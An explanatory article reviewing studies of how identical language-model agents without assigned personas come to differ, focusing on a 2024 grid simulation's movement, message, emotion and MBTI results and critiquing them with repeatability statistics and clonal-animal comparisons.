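# Spontaneous individuality among identical language-model agents without assigned personas

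## What would count as individuality among identical agents

In artificial intelligence research, spontaneous individuality means lasting differences in behavior that appear among agents that began as identical copies. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. At each step, the model reads some text, writes a message or chooses an action, and keeps some text for the next step. In several experiments since 2024, researchers started a group of agents from one model, gave none of them a personality or a past, and let them interact. The agents came to differ in how they moved, the words they used, the emotions their messages expressed, and the personality type a test assigned them. Whether these differences count as individuality depends on how the word is defined and on how much copies of one model would differ anyway.

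People ask whether copies stay alike for two reasons. The first is that many studies count copies as independent test subjects, but Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) argue in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* that a group of copies that have influenced one another is a single observation. The second is practical. Ferreira (2026) found in *Cognitive Cells* that adding copies of a small model to a team helps only when the copies do not make too many of the same mistakes.

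### What an agent consists of

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set in training and stay the same throughout these experiments. Everything else reaches the model through the prompt, the text it receives at a given step. A typical prompt contains instructions, the agent's name, a description of its situation, any messages from other agents, and its memory. The memory is text that the agent wrote earlier, which the program pastes into the next prompt. Agents with the same weights, instructions and settings are clones.

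The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If word *i* has score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the word's probability is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*). If the choice is between two words whose scores differ by 1, the program draws the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero.

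### Why clones can act differently

Ferreira names three sources of difference among copies with the same weights: sampling, context and history.

Because of sampling, the random draw just described, two clones with exactly the same prompt can write different messages at any temperature above zero. If neither clone remembers what it wrote, both draw from the same probabilities again at the next step, so the earlier difference has no effect. Ferreira notes that at temperature zero with identical prompts, a whole population is effectively one agent.

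A difference in context means that the clones' prompts are not quite the same. Suppose one clone's prompt contains the line "You are Agent 3 at position (12, 40)" and the other's "You are Agent 8 at position (31, 7)". Neither line describes a character, but different text produces different scores, so the two clones may respond differently even at temperature zero. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) reports a small example from a simulation of ten agents on a grid. The team gave the agents a 93-question personality test before any of them had moved or spoken, when their prompts differed only in name and position. Agents 0 to 7 answered every question alike, while Agents 8 and 9 gave slightly different answers. The team suggests name and position as a possible cause.

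Agents develop different histories when such small differences feed back into their prompts. For example, Agent 3's first message might reach a neighbor, which replies with something about a hill. Agent 3 then writes in its memory that it is exploring a hill with a companion. That sentence appears in its next prompt, making it more likely to mention hills again and perhaps to stay put. Agent 8 has no neighbor, notes that nobody is around, and moves on. After twenty steps, the two prompts may have little in common beyond the instructions. Ferreira hypothesizes that this divergence of memories could be enough to produce a stable division of labor among clones.

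Since the weights never change, any lasting difference between clones must be in the text of their prompts, so swapping two clones' complete prompts would also swap their characters. Sampling can start a difference, but it can persist only through the name, situation and memory in the prompt.

### The group first, the individuals afterwards

In most earlier simulations, the experimenters created the differences between agents themselves. The best-known is Generative Agents (2023), from researchers at Stanford University and DeepMind, in which agents scheduled their days and planned parties. Takata and colleagues point out that in this and similar work, the experimenters gave each agent a fixed personality at the start. This works for studying what a cast of characters will do together, but it cannot show where character comes from, because if an agent with a sociable persona (the description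 of character in its prompt) turns out to be sociable, the sociability came from the experimenter.

The grid study traces an idea called "Community First" to a 2023 talk by Takashi Ikegami, one of its three authors. Drawing on studies of animal communities, the idea holds that individuals gather first and develop individuality afterwards, within the group. Applying it to language models requires agents with no written character, so that any character they develop must come from somewhere else. The idea also makes the falsifiable prediction that clones living in a group should come to differ more than clones living alone.

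### Repeatability

Biologists who study animal personality had to deal with the same problem long before language models existed. Any group of animals will differ on any given afternoon. To call the differences individuality, a researcher must show that the same animals differ in the same way again later. The usual measure is repeatability, the share of all variation in a behavior that lies between individuals:

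R = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance among individuals, and V_within is the variance of each individual's behavior over time. R is near 1 when individuals differ from one another and each behaves consistently, and near 0 when each individual varies as much as the whole group.

An invented example shows what the formula measures. Three agents, A, B and C, each make ten moves per round, and an observer counts how often each stands still. The observer does this for four rounds in two different groups.

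| Group | Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Consistent | B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Consistent | C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Shuffled | A | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Shuffled | B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Shuffled | C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

In the consistent group, the squared distances of the twelve counts from their own agent's mean add up to 6. Dividing by 9 (twelve counts minus three means) gives V_within = 0.67. The three means, 3, 5 and 7, have a variance of 4. Averages of four noisy counts would differ somewhat even if the agents had the same underlying mean, so we subtract V_within/4, or 0.17, to get V_between = 3.83. R is then 3.83/4.50 = 0.85.

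The shuffled group contains the same three numbers in every round, assigned to different agents. Its means are all 5, V_within rises to 4.22, and the estimate of V_between is below zero, which in practice means no detectable individuality. The spread in any single round is identical in the two groups, so a snapshot of agents at the end of a simulation cannot show whether they have individuality, however varied they look.

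*Repeatability for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data* (Nakagawa and Schielzeth, 2010) describes the non-repeatable part of variation as measurement error plus flexibility, so a low R can mean either a poor test or a changeable subject. R is also called an intraclass correlation, a term Zheng and colleagues use for a different measure. The values they report for their clones, -0.079 to 0.129, measure how alike the agents within one simulation are, not how consistent each agent is over time.

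*The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) collected 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species and found an average of 0.37. Individual differences in animals are therefore real but modest, with well over half of the variation lying within individuals. Aggression and habitat choice were among the more repeatable behaviors, and general activity and mate preference were among the least. Repeatability was also higher when measurements were close together in time, although this appeared only after Bell and colleagues excluded two unusually large studies. An agent can thus show repeatability more easily on two personality tests given a few steps apart than on two given far apart.

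### Four claims, and what clonal animals show about each

Discussions of agent individuality often conflate four claims: that agents change, that they differ from one another, that the differences last, and that interaction caused them. Each needs its own evidence. The closest biological parallel to identical agents is genetically identical animals. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* describes findings of individual differences in inbred mice, clonal fish, fruit flies and pea aphids. In these animals too, some of the four claims can be true without the others.

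Comparing one agent before and after is enough to show change, but not individuality. If ten agents all become more cheerful by the same amount, they are still as alike as they were. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 Amazon mollies, an all-female fish whose young are genetic copies of the mother, for the first four weeks of life. Some of the fish lived in water that carried the scent of a predator. On average, those fish swam more slowly and kept closer to shelter, but the share of variation that lay between individuals was no different from that in the unthreatened fish.

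**Difference** requires the spread between agents to exceed what each agent's own variation would produce, and differentiation requires that spread to grow over time. Freund and colleagues (2013; annotated in Science in the Classroom as *New neurons stand out from the crowd*) kept 40 inbred mice in one large, furnished enclosure for three months. They tracked each mouse with radio tags and computed its roaming entropy, which is high when a mouse spreads its time evenly over the whole territory and low when it keeps to a few spots. The variance between mice rose 22-fold from the first of four periods to the last.

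That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the score was a running total. If every mouse had kept its own constant level, its total after four periods would have been four times its first score, and the variance would have been 4² = 16 times as large without any divergence. But a mouse's first score would then have predicted very well how fast its total rose afterwards, and it did not predict this reliably, so new differences probably did arise. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues, 2023) gives better support, because it averaged roaming entropy within each period instead of adding it up. The variance between its 38 mice still increased over 12 weeks, as some mice kept roaming widely while others roamed less and less.

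Showing that differences persist requires measuring the same individuals repeatedly. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) tracked 26 Amazon mollies for 70 days, each alone in its tank from birth. The repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day, early differences predicted behavior ten weeks later, and the differences grew stronger with age. Gallagher and colleagues also found that repeatability rose with age, but it started low, and for speed it stayed under 0.2 until after the third week. They attribute the difference between the two studies partly to having more fish and more mothers, which let them separate individual differences from family differences.

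A difference between agents should also persist when their situation changes. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* tested for this in 18 genetically identical mice, checking whether each mouse's behavior in one session correlated with its behavior in the next. The drinks on offer and the rules for reaching them changed over the five sessions. For a language-model agent, the equivalent change would be a new task or a new set of neighbors.

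Claims about **cause** are the hardest to establish, and Community First depends on one. Observing mice diverge while living together doesn't show that living together made them diverge. Testing that requires comparing animals that have spent different amounts of time together, as Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) did in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*. They split broods of Amazon mollies into three groups, which spent their first 0, 7 or 28 days with siblings and then lived behind sponge dividers. At seven weeks, they measured four times how far each of 94 fish swam in five minutes in an open tank.

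Among the fish that had never had company, variance was 19.36 between individuals and 39.35 within them. The between-individual share of the total is therefore 0.33, close to the 0.35 that Bierbach and colleagues report from their full statistical model. The share was also 0.35 for fish that had seven days of company, and 0.29 for those that had 28 days. Individuality appeared without direct contact, and contact did not increase it.

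That is some evidence against the idea that the group has to come first, at least in this species. But the uncertainty ranges were wide (0.13 to 0.52 for the isolated fish), so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The fish with company had also been separated again for three to six weeks before the test, so the experiment measured the lasting effect of early company rather than the effect of current company.

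If the company of others does not cause individuality, some difference present at the start may. In the study by Gallagher and colleagues, the mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variance in swimming speed, and the individual fish for only 6%. For time spent near shelter, the mother accounted for 2% and the individual for 27%. The mothers were also clones kept in the same conditions, and their behavior did not predict that of their young. Some unmeasured difference existed before the experiment began, and it greatly affected swimming speed but hardly affected time spent near shelter.

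Language-model agents have an advantage over fish here because an experimenter can read their whole starting state and make it identical to the last character. The experimenter can then run one set of clones together and another set separately, with the same number of steps and the same kind of memory, and repeat both conditions many times, since agents that share a history are not independent cases. If the solitary clones diverge just as much, interaction did not cause the difference, however distinct the agents in the group appear.

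## The 2024 grid simulation: movement, messages, hashtags and emotions

To try out Community First, a University of Tokyo team put ten agents on an empty grid, let them move and exchange messages for 100 steps, and looked for differences between them. The agents had no task. The team published the study in the journal *Entropy* in December 2024 as *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*.

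All ten agents ran on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta released in July 2023. The program sampled each token at a temperature of 0.7, keeping only the 40 most likely tokens and then only enough of those to cover 95% of the probability. Llama 2 is now an older model, so the results show how one early system behaved. For a second model, GPT-4, the team reports only a bias in the direction of movement.

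The grid measured 50 by 50 squares and wrapped around, so an agent that walked off the right side came back on the left. Each agent received messages from every other agent within five squares, counting a diagonal move as one square. This range covered an 11 × 11 block, or about 5% of the grid. The program placed the agents at random, so with ten agents, each had a 64% chance of starting with nobody in range.

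### One step of the simulation

All agents went through each step at the same time, in this order:

1. **Message.** The model received the agent's name, its coordinates, its memory, the messages it had last received and an instruction to write to nearby agents. It produced a new message.
2. **Reception.** The program checked which agents were in range of each other and delivered the messages. An agent with no neighbors received the words "No Messages".
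3. **Memory.** The model received the agent's old memory and the new messages, with an instruction to summarize the situation. The new summary replaced the old one.
4. **Movement.** The model received the new summary, the name and the coordinates, and chose between "x+1", "x-1", "y+1", "y-1" and "stay". The program converted the answer into a move.

The summary was therefore the only record of an agent's past. The team capped the model's output at 256 word fragments, somewhat under 200 English words, and the agent rewrote the summary 100 times per run. Anything one version left out was lost unless a neighbor mentioned it again. Agents also received messages only from others, so an agent that wrote about a cave would have a record of this at the next step only if its summary also mentioned the cave or a neighbor replied about it.

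An earlier version of the article, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), prints some of these texts, including Agent 0's memory at the first and last steps. At step 1, the memory records that Agent 0 is at (24, 48), that Agent 1 has sent a greeting from (26, 2), just across the wrapped edge, and that there is no particular goal. At step 100, it is a list of six points about an alliance of ten agents searching a mysterious field for hidden treasure. The alliance has a voting system and a rotating leadership, and Agent 0 proposes to lead an investigation into a strange pattern in the trees.

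The simulation contained no treasure or trees. The treasure first appeared in a message from Agent 0 at step 10 and the trees in another at step 16, so both inventions lasted through more than 80 rewrites of the agent's summary. A short summary can therefore preserve part of an agent's history for a long time. But most of Agent 0's summary was about the group. Five of its six points describe what "we" have agreed or intend to do, and only one is specific to Agent 0.

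### Who stood still

Over the whole run, the agents all drifted up and to the right. "y+1" and "x+1" were the most common moves, "stay" was less than half as common as either, and "y-1" and "x-1" were rare. The model also chose some moves more often than others when the team renamed them "right", "left", "up" and "down", or used compass directions. Because all ten agents shared this bias, it doesn't distinguish them, and the team treats it as a constant background.

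Differences showed up in the use of "stay". All ten agents stayed put at the first step. After that, the team describes eight of them as follows:

| Agents | Company during the run | Use of "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | In a group | Frequent |
| 3, 7 | None | Not frequent |
| 5, 8 | Joined a group partway through | Only after joining |
| 9 | At the first step only | Frequent |

As an example of the pace, Agent 0 went from (24, 48) at step 1 to (26, 1) at step 10, two squares to the right and three up. Five of its nine moves account for that distance. On the other four, it either stayed in place or made moves that cancelled out.

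The team concludes that agents stay if they have had company. This rule fits all eight agents, but only if one step of company is enough to make Agent 9 stay often for the rest of the run. A simpler rule, that agents stay while they *have* company, fits seven of the eight.

Under the simpler rule, staying is a response to circumstances, and any of the clones would presumably respond in the same way. Agents 5 and 8 behaved differently alone than in a group. In the repeatability formula, that counts as variation within an individual, which lowers R. Agent 9 is the only one whose habit does not match its current surroundings, so it is the best candidate for individuality in the movement data.

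Agent 9 is a single case with several possible explanations. Its early contact may have left a trace in its summary that each rewrite preserved. Or the contact may have been irrelevant, and a chance phrase about waiting or exploring nearby may have entered the summary and become self-sustaining. Agent 9's messages often mention a "cave system", which would be a reason to stay in one place. This is a guess, since Takata and colleagues printed only Agent 0's memories.

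The direction of cause is also unclear for the other agents. Having other agents nearby may lead an agent to stay put, but two agents that stop next to each other also remain in range because neither is moving.

Another possibility is that the program, rather than the model, produced some of the "stay" commands. The model answered in ordinary language, and the team does not report what the program did with an answer that named no move or named two. If it treated such answers as "stay", an agent whose long and confusing summary led to unclear answers would appear to stand still by choice. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 other simulations with language-model agents and found that 93% of the papers did not report how often the program failed to interpret the model's output. Only one person coded the papers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the omission is clearly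 widespread.

### Memories, messages and invented places

To compare the agents' memories and messages, the team converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The memories were widely spread across agents. The messages formed a few clusters by topic, and agents in the same group wrote similar messages.

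The team argues that messages tend to become alike because they are open to others, while memories do not because they are private. The second half is less convincing. The prompts for rewriting a memory and for writing a message both contained the agent's old memory and its neighbors' messages, so private and public texts were equally exposed to the neighbors. The instructions differed, however. A summary of "the situation" naturally includes the agent's own position and history, while a message to strangers begins with a greeting. The maps may show little more than the effect of these instructions, and nobody tested the two explanations against each other.

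The team also listed up to 100 of the most frequent words in each agent's messages. "Field" was prominent for Agents 0, 1, 2 and 8, "think" for Agents 2 and 6, "hill" for Agent 6 and "cave system" for Agent 9. No two agents had the same list, but two samples of a hundred messages from a single agent would also give different lists. The team could have tested whether the vocabularies were individual by splitting each agent's messages into two halves and checking whether the halves resembled each other more than they resembled other agents' messages, but it reports no such comparison.

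Hills and caves are more interesting than "field" because nothing in the simulation corresponds to them. The team calls these inventions hallucinations, defines them as words about features or objects in the environment, and had GPT-4o count them in the messages. It traces four examples:

| Invented object | First appearance | Group in which it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Step 4, Agent 2 | The group with hills |
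| Treasure | Step 10, Agent 0 | The group with trees |
| Trees | Step 16, Agent 0 | The group with treasure |
| Hill | Step 19, Agent 2 | The group with caves |

One group of agents discussed caves and hills while another discussed treasure and trees. Each detail an agent invented became part of the text used to generate the next message. In the sample messages, Agent 0 proposes finding "the hidden treasure or secret" at step 10, and six steps later it suggests that the shape of the trees may be a map to the treasure.

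But not every shared word had spread from one agent to another. Agent 9 must have come up with its "cave system" independently, because it had been alone since the first step and no agent mentioned a cave until step 4. A language model talking about exploring an empty field will probably often mention caves, because they are common in stories about exploration. If two agents in a group both mention a cave, one may have copied the other, or both may have drawn on what the model learned in training. A fair estimate of copying would subtract the rate at which agents with no contact produce the same words.

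The sample messages also show that the model kept only loose track of the agents' identities. Takata and colleagues attribute the first cave message to Agent 2, but the sender calls itself Agent 4 and mentions having just heard from Agent 2. Either the label is wrong or the model had taken on a neighbor's name. At step 19, Agent 2 endorses Agent 9's suggestion to move clockwise, although Agent 9 had been out of every other agent's range for 18 steps. Either the suggestion had remained in some agent's summary all that time or Agent 9 never made it. Both cases matter for a study of individuality because the agents initially differed only in name and position.

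### Hashtags and synchronized emotions

At step 1, Agent 0 ended a message with the hashtags "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition". Agent 1, which was in range, began to use them too, as did Agent 8 after joining the group later. The tags stayed in use until step 34. The team interprets this as the formation of a social norm. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the same group's later paper on simulated agents choosing whether to visit a bar, describes hashtags spreading again in one representative run.

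"Norm" is a strong word for this use of hashtags. Language models readily continue patterns in their prompts, and those prompts included neighbors' hashtags. To call the hashtags a norm, we would want some sign that agents expected others to use them or reacted when others didn't.

Shared hashtags are evidence that the agents were becoming more alike. The tag "#agent0", for example, began as a label for one agent and ended up in the messages of three. The agents' use of hashtags showed more individuality at step 1 than at step 30.

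In other experiments, copies easily came to agree with one another. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a study in which agents chose between two meaningless options and reached agreement without any reward for it. Downes and colleagues reconstructed a game in which 24 copies of one model repeatedly met in pairs and picked one of two letters, scoring points when they matched. In the basic version, the copies reached near-complete agreement after about 16 rounds on average. They settled on M in seven of 20 runs and on Q in the rest.

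In that game, interaction made the agents within a run alike but left separate runs different from each other. A single run of the grid simulation mixes these two effects together. The two main groups on the Tokyo grid were rather like two runs of the game, one with its caves and the other with its treasure. Agents from different groups look like distinct individuals, but much of the difference between them is a difference between their groups. A test for individuality would have to compare agents within the same group.

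The emotion results have the same problem. A small classifier based on the language model BERT scored every message for sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. Joy was high for all agents almost throughout, as one would expect from a chat model that opens its messages with smiling emojis. Several times, joy fell and fear rose at the same moment for Agents 0 and 1, which were in the same group. Agents 2, 4 and 6 also formed a group, but their scores did not move together in this way.

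Agents 0 and 1 probably synchronized because they were reading each other's messages. Agent 0's treasure message at step 10 mentions avoiding "potential dangers", and a reply on the same subject would use similar words. This would be another case of agents becoming alike. The synchrony occurred in only one of the two groups the team compares.

As evidence of individual differences, the team cites Agent 4, whose love score rose around step 90, Agent 5, whose sadness rose at times, and Agent 6, whose anger rose around step 50. But ten agents writing 100 messages each, with six scores per message, produce 6,000 scores, and some will stand out in any run. A brief rise at step 50 does not show that Agent 6 is generally angrier than the others. Better evidence would be an agent that scored higher on average than its neighbors in both halves of the run, but the team does not report each agent's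 averages by half.

### Changing how far messages travel

The best evidence in the study comes from a second experiment. The team varied the message range from 0 to 25 squares in steps of five and ran the simulation ten times at each range, for a total of 60 runs. Each run took about six hours on an A100 data-center GPU, or about 360 hours in total.

At range 0, the agents exchanged no messages. At range 25, every message reached everyone, because no two squares on a wrapped grid of this size are further apart than that. If the agents are scattered at random, their average number of neighbors is:

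| Message range | Share of the grid in range | Average number of other agents in range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 15 | 38% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 25 | 100% | 9 |

The drift up and to the right was about the same at every range, but the use of "stay" varied. Agents rarely stayed at range 0 and often did at ranges of 5 and above, though less often when the range was very wide. Here the researchers set the amount of contact themselves and repeated each condition, so this is decent causal evidence that receiving messages makes these agents stand still more. It also supports the simpler reading of the first run, that staying is mostly a common reaction to having other agents in range.

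The team suggests that standing still is a good strategy for continuing a conversation, and that broadcast messages influence the agents less. That fits the decline at wide ranges, since an agent that can hear everyone from anywhere gains nothing by stopping. But the model would have to infer this from its prompt. Alternatively, messages from nearby agents might simply have contained more talk about nearby places.

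Hashtags lasted longest when messages could travel only a short distance. At range 0 they vanished quickly, which follows almost directly from how the program worked. An agent did not receive its own messages, so a tag that no other agent read was absent from every later prompt unless the model generated it again. If a neighbor repeated the tag, its inventor received it back, and the two could keep it in use by repeating it to each other.

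The number of different hashtags fell as the communication range grew, and few new ones appeared when every agent could hear every other. The team thinks hashtags summarize a conversation, and do so less well when conversations become more varied. A simpler explanation is that each separate group settles on its own hashtags, so fewer groups produce fewer different hashtags even if the agents are just as inclined to use them.

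By contrast, GPT-4o found more invented objects as the range widened. This was a count of occurrences, so it mixes invention with repetition. At range 25, one agent's treasure can turn up in nine other agents' messages, while at range 0 it can't spread to anyone else's. The team also argues that the inventions kept the conversation varied. Inventions and variety both increased with range, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. One could test this by deleting the invented objects from messages before delivery and seeing whether variety dropped.

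Increasing the range also made the messages more varied, measured by how far apart they lay on the two-dimensional map. The agents covered more subjects, but different agents' messages on any one topic became more similar. It is hard to tell whether the added variety reflects individuality, because the map pools the messages. It would look varied if ten agents each stuck to a favorite subject, which would be individuality, but also if all ten moved together from subject to subject over 100 steps, which would not.

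These results don't support the term "phase transition", under which the article presents them. In physics, the term means an abrupt change of state, such as water freezing. The clearest jump, in the use of "stay", is between no messages and some messages. The article describes the other changes as trends, and the team identifies no critical range at which behavior suddenly shifts.

The range-0 runs are very nearly the solitary control that Community First needs. The team reports that more personality types appeared when agents could exchange messages, but frustratingly it does not compare how much agents differed in movement, vocabulary or emotion with and without contact. For movement, it reports the average frequency of each command at each range, which shows how contact changed agents in general. It could also have measured how much the ten agents in each run differed in their use of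 "stay", for example, and checked whether the differences were larger in the runs with contact.

### One run, and sensitivity to how it began

The findings about particular agents, such as Agent 9's staying or Agent 6's hills, come from a single run, so they amount to one independent observation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work with language-model agents, and uses 30 runs with different random draws instead. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) credits the Tokyo study and similar ones with having established emergent individuality "observationally", but says they left the mechanism implicit. The evidence is observational, but it seems generous to say that it established emergent individuality.

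A single run cannot show why one agent became the one that stays. In the published article, Takata and colleagues added a sentence attributing the divergence of personalities to differentiation through interaction, rather than to the sensitivity to initial conditions known from dynamical systems.

Sensitivity to initial conditions has a fairly exact meaning. Take two copies of a system that start a tiny distance D(0) apart. The system is sensitive if the distance grows roughly exponentially,

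D(t) ≈ D(0) · exp(λt)

with λ above zero. At λ = 0.1, for example, a difference doubles about every seven steps. To test for this, an experimenter first removes the randomness, so that a repeated run comes out identical. Then the experimenter changes something trivial at the start and measures how fast the two runs separate. An exact repetition alone is not enough: as *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) notes, it shows only that the same start leads to the same transcript, and nothing about what a small change would do.

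In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy problems for 20 rounds, with each agent stating its preferences among three options every round. With randomness removed, repeated runs were identical. The researchers then prepared 20 versions of each problem that differed only in phrasing or formatting. The committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds in nearly all 12 problems, and the final recommendation often changed.

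Agents also judged the problems once, without discussion, and in many cases the wording then affected the decision less. Discussion tended to amplify small differences, though it was not the only source of instability. In separate runs on commercial systems, limiting the agents' memory to the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 reduced the divergence in all four problems tested.

The size of the effect varied a lot. In repeated runs of one problem on a commercial system at temperature zero, committees of identical agents without assigned roles had λ = 0.022, so the distance between runs grew by about 45% from round 3 to round 20. Committees that mixed different models had λ = 0.095, enough for the distance to grow fivefold over the same rounds. Clones without personas were therefore among the more stable committees, although their runs still diverged.

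These committees had a task, unlike the Tokyo agents, so their numbers do not apply to the Tokyo simulation. But the experiment undermines the Tokyo team's choice between interaction and sensitivity, because interaction can make a system sensitive to its starting conditions. For example, an agent that starts one square further to the left may meet a different neighbor and end up with a different summary. Interaction would then produce the difference, but the starting square would determine which neighbor the agent met.

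The Tokyo team reports no test of this kind. The temperature of 0.7 also complicates such a test, because two runs from exactly the same start would diverge anyway. A useful experiment would place the ten agents on the same squares many times and change only the random draws. If Agent 9 stayed in most runs, its name or position would be the cause. If a different agent stayed each time, the cause would be chance, and the remaining question would be whether agents without any contact also develop such lasting habits. If the ten runs at range 5 began from the same positions, they may already provide part of the answer. The team offers its code and data on request.

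## The personality-test result and what chance would produce

Takata and colleagues also gave all ten agents a personality test before the first step and after the last. Nine of the ten had the same type at the start. At the end, the agents had five different types among them, and the team concludes that each agent had developed a personality by communicating with the others.

The test was the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people on four either-or scales. Extraversion or introversion (E/I) concerns whether a person draws energy from company or solitude. Sensing or intuition (S/N) describes how they take in information, thinking or feeling (T/F) how they make decisions, and judging or perceiving (J/P) whether they plan ahead or stay flexible. One letter from each scale makes a type, such as INFJ, so there are 16 types.

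### How the agents took the test

The Tokyo team followed the procedure in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (Pan and Zeng, 2023), which gave the test to six language models. The test has 93 questions, each with an option A and an option B. In one question, A is often acting or speaking without thinking, and B is acting according to reason. Pan and Zeng compared the scores the model computed for "A" and "B" as the next word and recorded the option with the higher score, rather than having the model write out an answer. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Each scale uses 21 to 27 answers, and the side with more answers determines the letter for that scale.

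To test the agents, the Tokyo team took the prompt that normally asked for a move and replaced its instruction with the test questions. The prompt still included the agent's name, coordinates and memory summary, so the agent's experiences could affect its answers only through the summary or the coordinates. Before the first step, the memory slot contained "no memory".

The team does not state whether it also recorded the higher-scoring letter, but Agents 0 to 7 gave identical answers in the first round, which suggests that it did. If the program had instead drawn answers at random, all eight agents would have agreed only 43% of the time on a question where the model favored one letter by 90% to 10%. Agreement on all 93 questions would have required the model to give one letter a probability near 100% every time. Random draws during the test are therefore an unlikely source of the differences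 at the end, which probably came from the text in the prompts.

### Shared movement and growing spread

The results were as follows, with the company each agent had during the run:

| Agent | Company | Before step 1 | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a group | INFJ | ESFJ |
| 1 | In a group | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 2 | In a group | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 3 | None | INFJ | ENTJ |
| 4 | In a group | INFJ | ISTJ |
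| 5 | Joined a group partway | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 6 | In a group | INFJ | ESTJ |
| 7 | None | INFJ | ENTJ |
| 8 | Joined a group partway | INFJ | ENTJ |
| 9 | First step only | INTJ | ISFJ |

The agents became much less alike by one measure, the chance that two agents picked at random have different types. Ten agents make 45 pairs. At the start, only the nine pairs that included Agent 9 differed, so the chance was 9/45, or 0.2. At the end, 36 pairs differed, so the chance was 0.8.

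But much of the movement was in the same direction, as the separate scales show:

| Scale | Start | End | Chance that two agents differ, start | Chance that two agents differ, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E/I | 0 E, 10 I | 5 E, 5 I | 0 | 0.56 |
| S/N | 0 S, 10 N | 7 S, 3 N | 0 | 0.47 |
| T/F | 1 T, 9 F | 8 T, 2 F | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| J/P | 10 J, 0 P | 10 J, 0 P | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the ten agents changed their letter on the thinking-feeling scale, more than on any other scale. Eight of them went from feeling to thinking, so the change was mostly drift in one direction and added little to the differences between agents. Only five agents changed on the extraversion scale, but that split the group five to five.

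The table also shows that Agents 3 and 7, which were alone throughout, each changed two letters of their type, a result the team does not discuss. Every other agent also changed two letters, except Agent 6, which changed three. In this run, types changed about as much without messages as with them. This is some evidence against the claim that the personalities came from communication within the group, though two solitary agents are too few to settle it.

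### What coin flips would give

To judge whether five personality types among ten agents is a lot of variety, we can work out how many types would appear if the answers were random.

Suppose the fourth letter is always J, as it was for all ten agents in both tests, and a fair coin decides each of the other three. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible types, all equally likely. A given agent misses a particular type, say ISTJ, with probability 7/8. All ten agents miss it with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or 0.26, so at least one agent has it with probability 0.74. The same is true of each of the eight types, and the expected number of types is

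8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

The full distribution is:

| Number of types among ten agents | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 6% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 6 | 43% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 8 | 3% |

Coin flips would give five types or fewer about a third of the time. With coin flips, two randomly chosen agents would have different types with probability 7/8, or 0.875, slightly more than the 0.8 among the ten agents in the simulation.

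The coins can also be weighted to match how often each letter appeared among the agents at the end (50% E, 70% S and 80% T). Independent draws would then give 4.9 types on average. This comparison is partly circular, because the percentages come from the same ten agents, but it still means that the letters did not combine in any unusual way.

Counting types could hardly have produced a convincing result, because even if the agents had developed strong and lasting personalities, the number of types would have looked much like chance. There can be at most eight types when every agent is a J, and coin flips produce seven or eight a quarter of the time. Checking whether each agent got the same result when retested would have been a better test, but the team tested each agent only once after it had acquired a memory.

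### A fairer comparison

The coin model is seriously limited because the language model did not answer at random when the prompt was fixed. All eight agents gave the same 93 answers at the start. If each had flipped three coins, the chance of all eight getting the same type would have been about one in two million. The differences at the end came from differences in the agents' prompts.

A more useful test would measure how much the answers vary with *any* change of text. An experimenter could keep the ten names and coordinates, fill the memory slots with ten unrelated passages of about the same length (a recipe, a football report, a paragraph on tax law), and ask the 93 questions. If that also gave about five types, the result on the grid would show only that the model's answers depend on whatever text comes before the question. If it gave one or two types, the agents' histories would have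 produced more variety in the answers than unrelated text does.

A second check would be to reword each agent's summary without changing its content. An agent with a personality should keep its type, or at least most of its answers. The team reports neither check, although both would be easy to run because they need only the test, not the six-hour simulation.

Agent 9 was the only INTJ at the start, when only its name and position distinguished it from the others, so agents can differ in type without differing in character. Some of the variety in types at the end may therefore come from the agents' coordinates, which still differed. The team could have ruled this out by using the same name and position in all ten prompts for the final test.

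Agent 9's early difference did not last, either. It began as the only thinking type and ended as one of the two feeling types.

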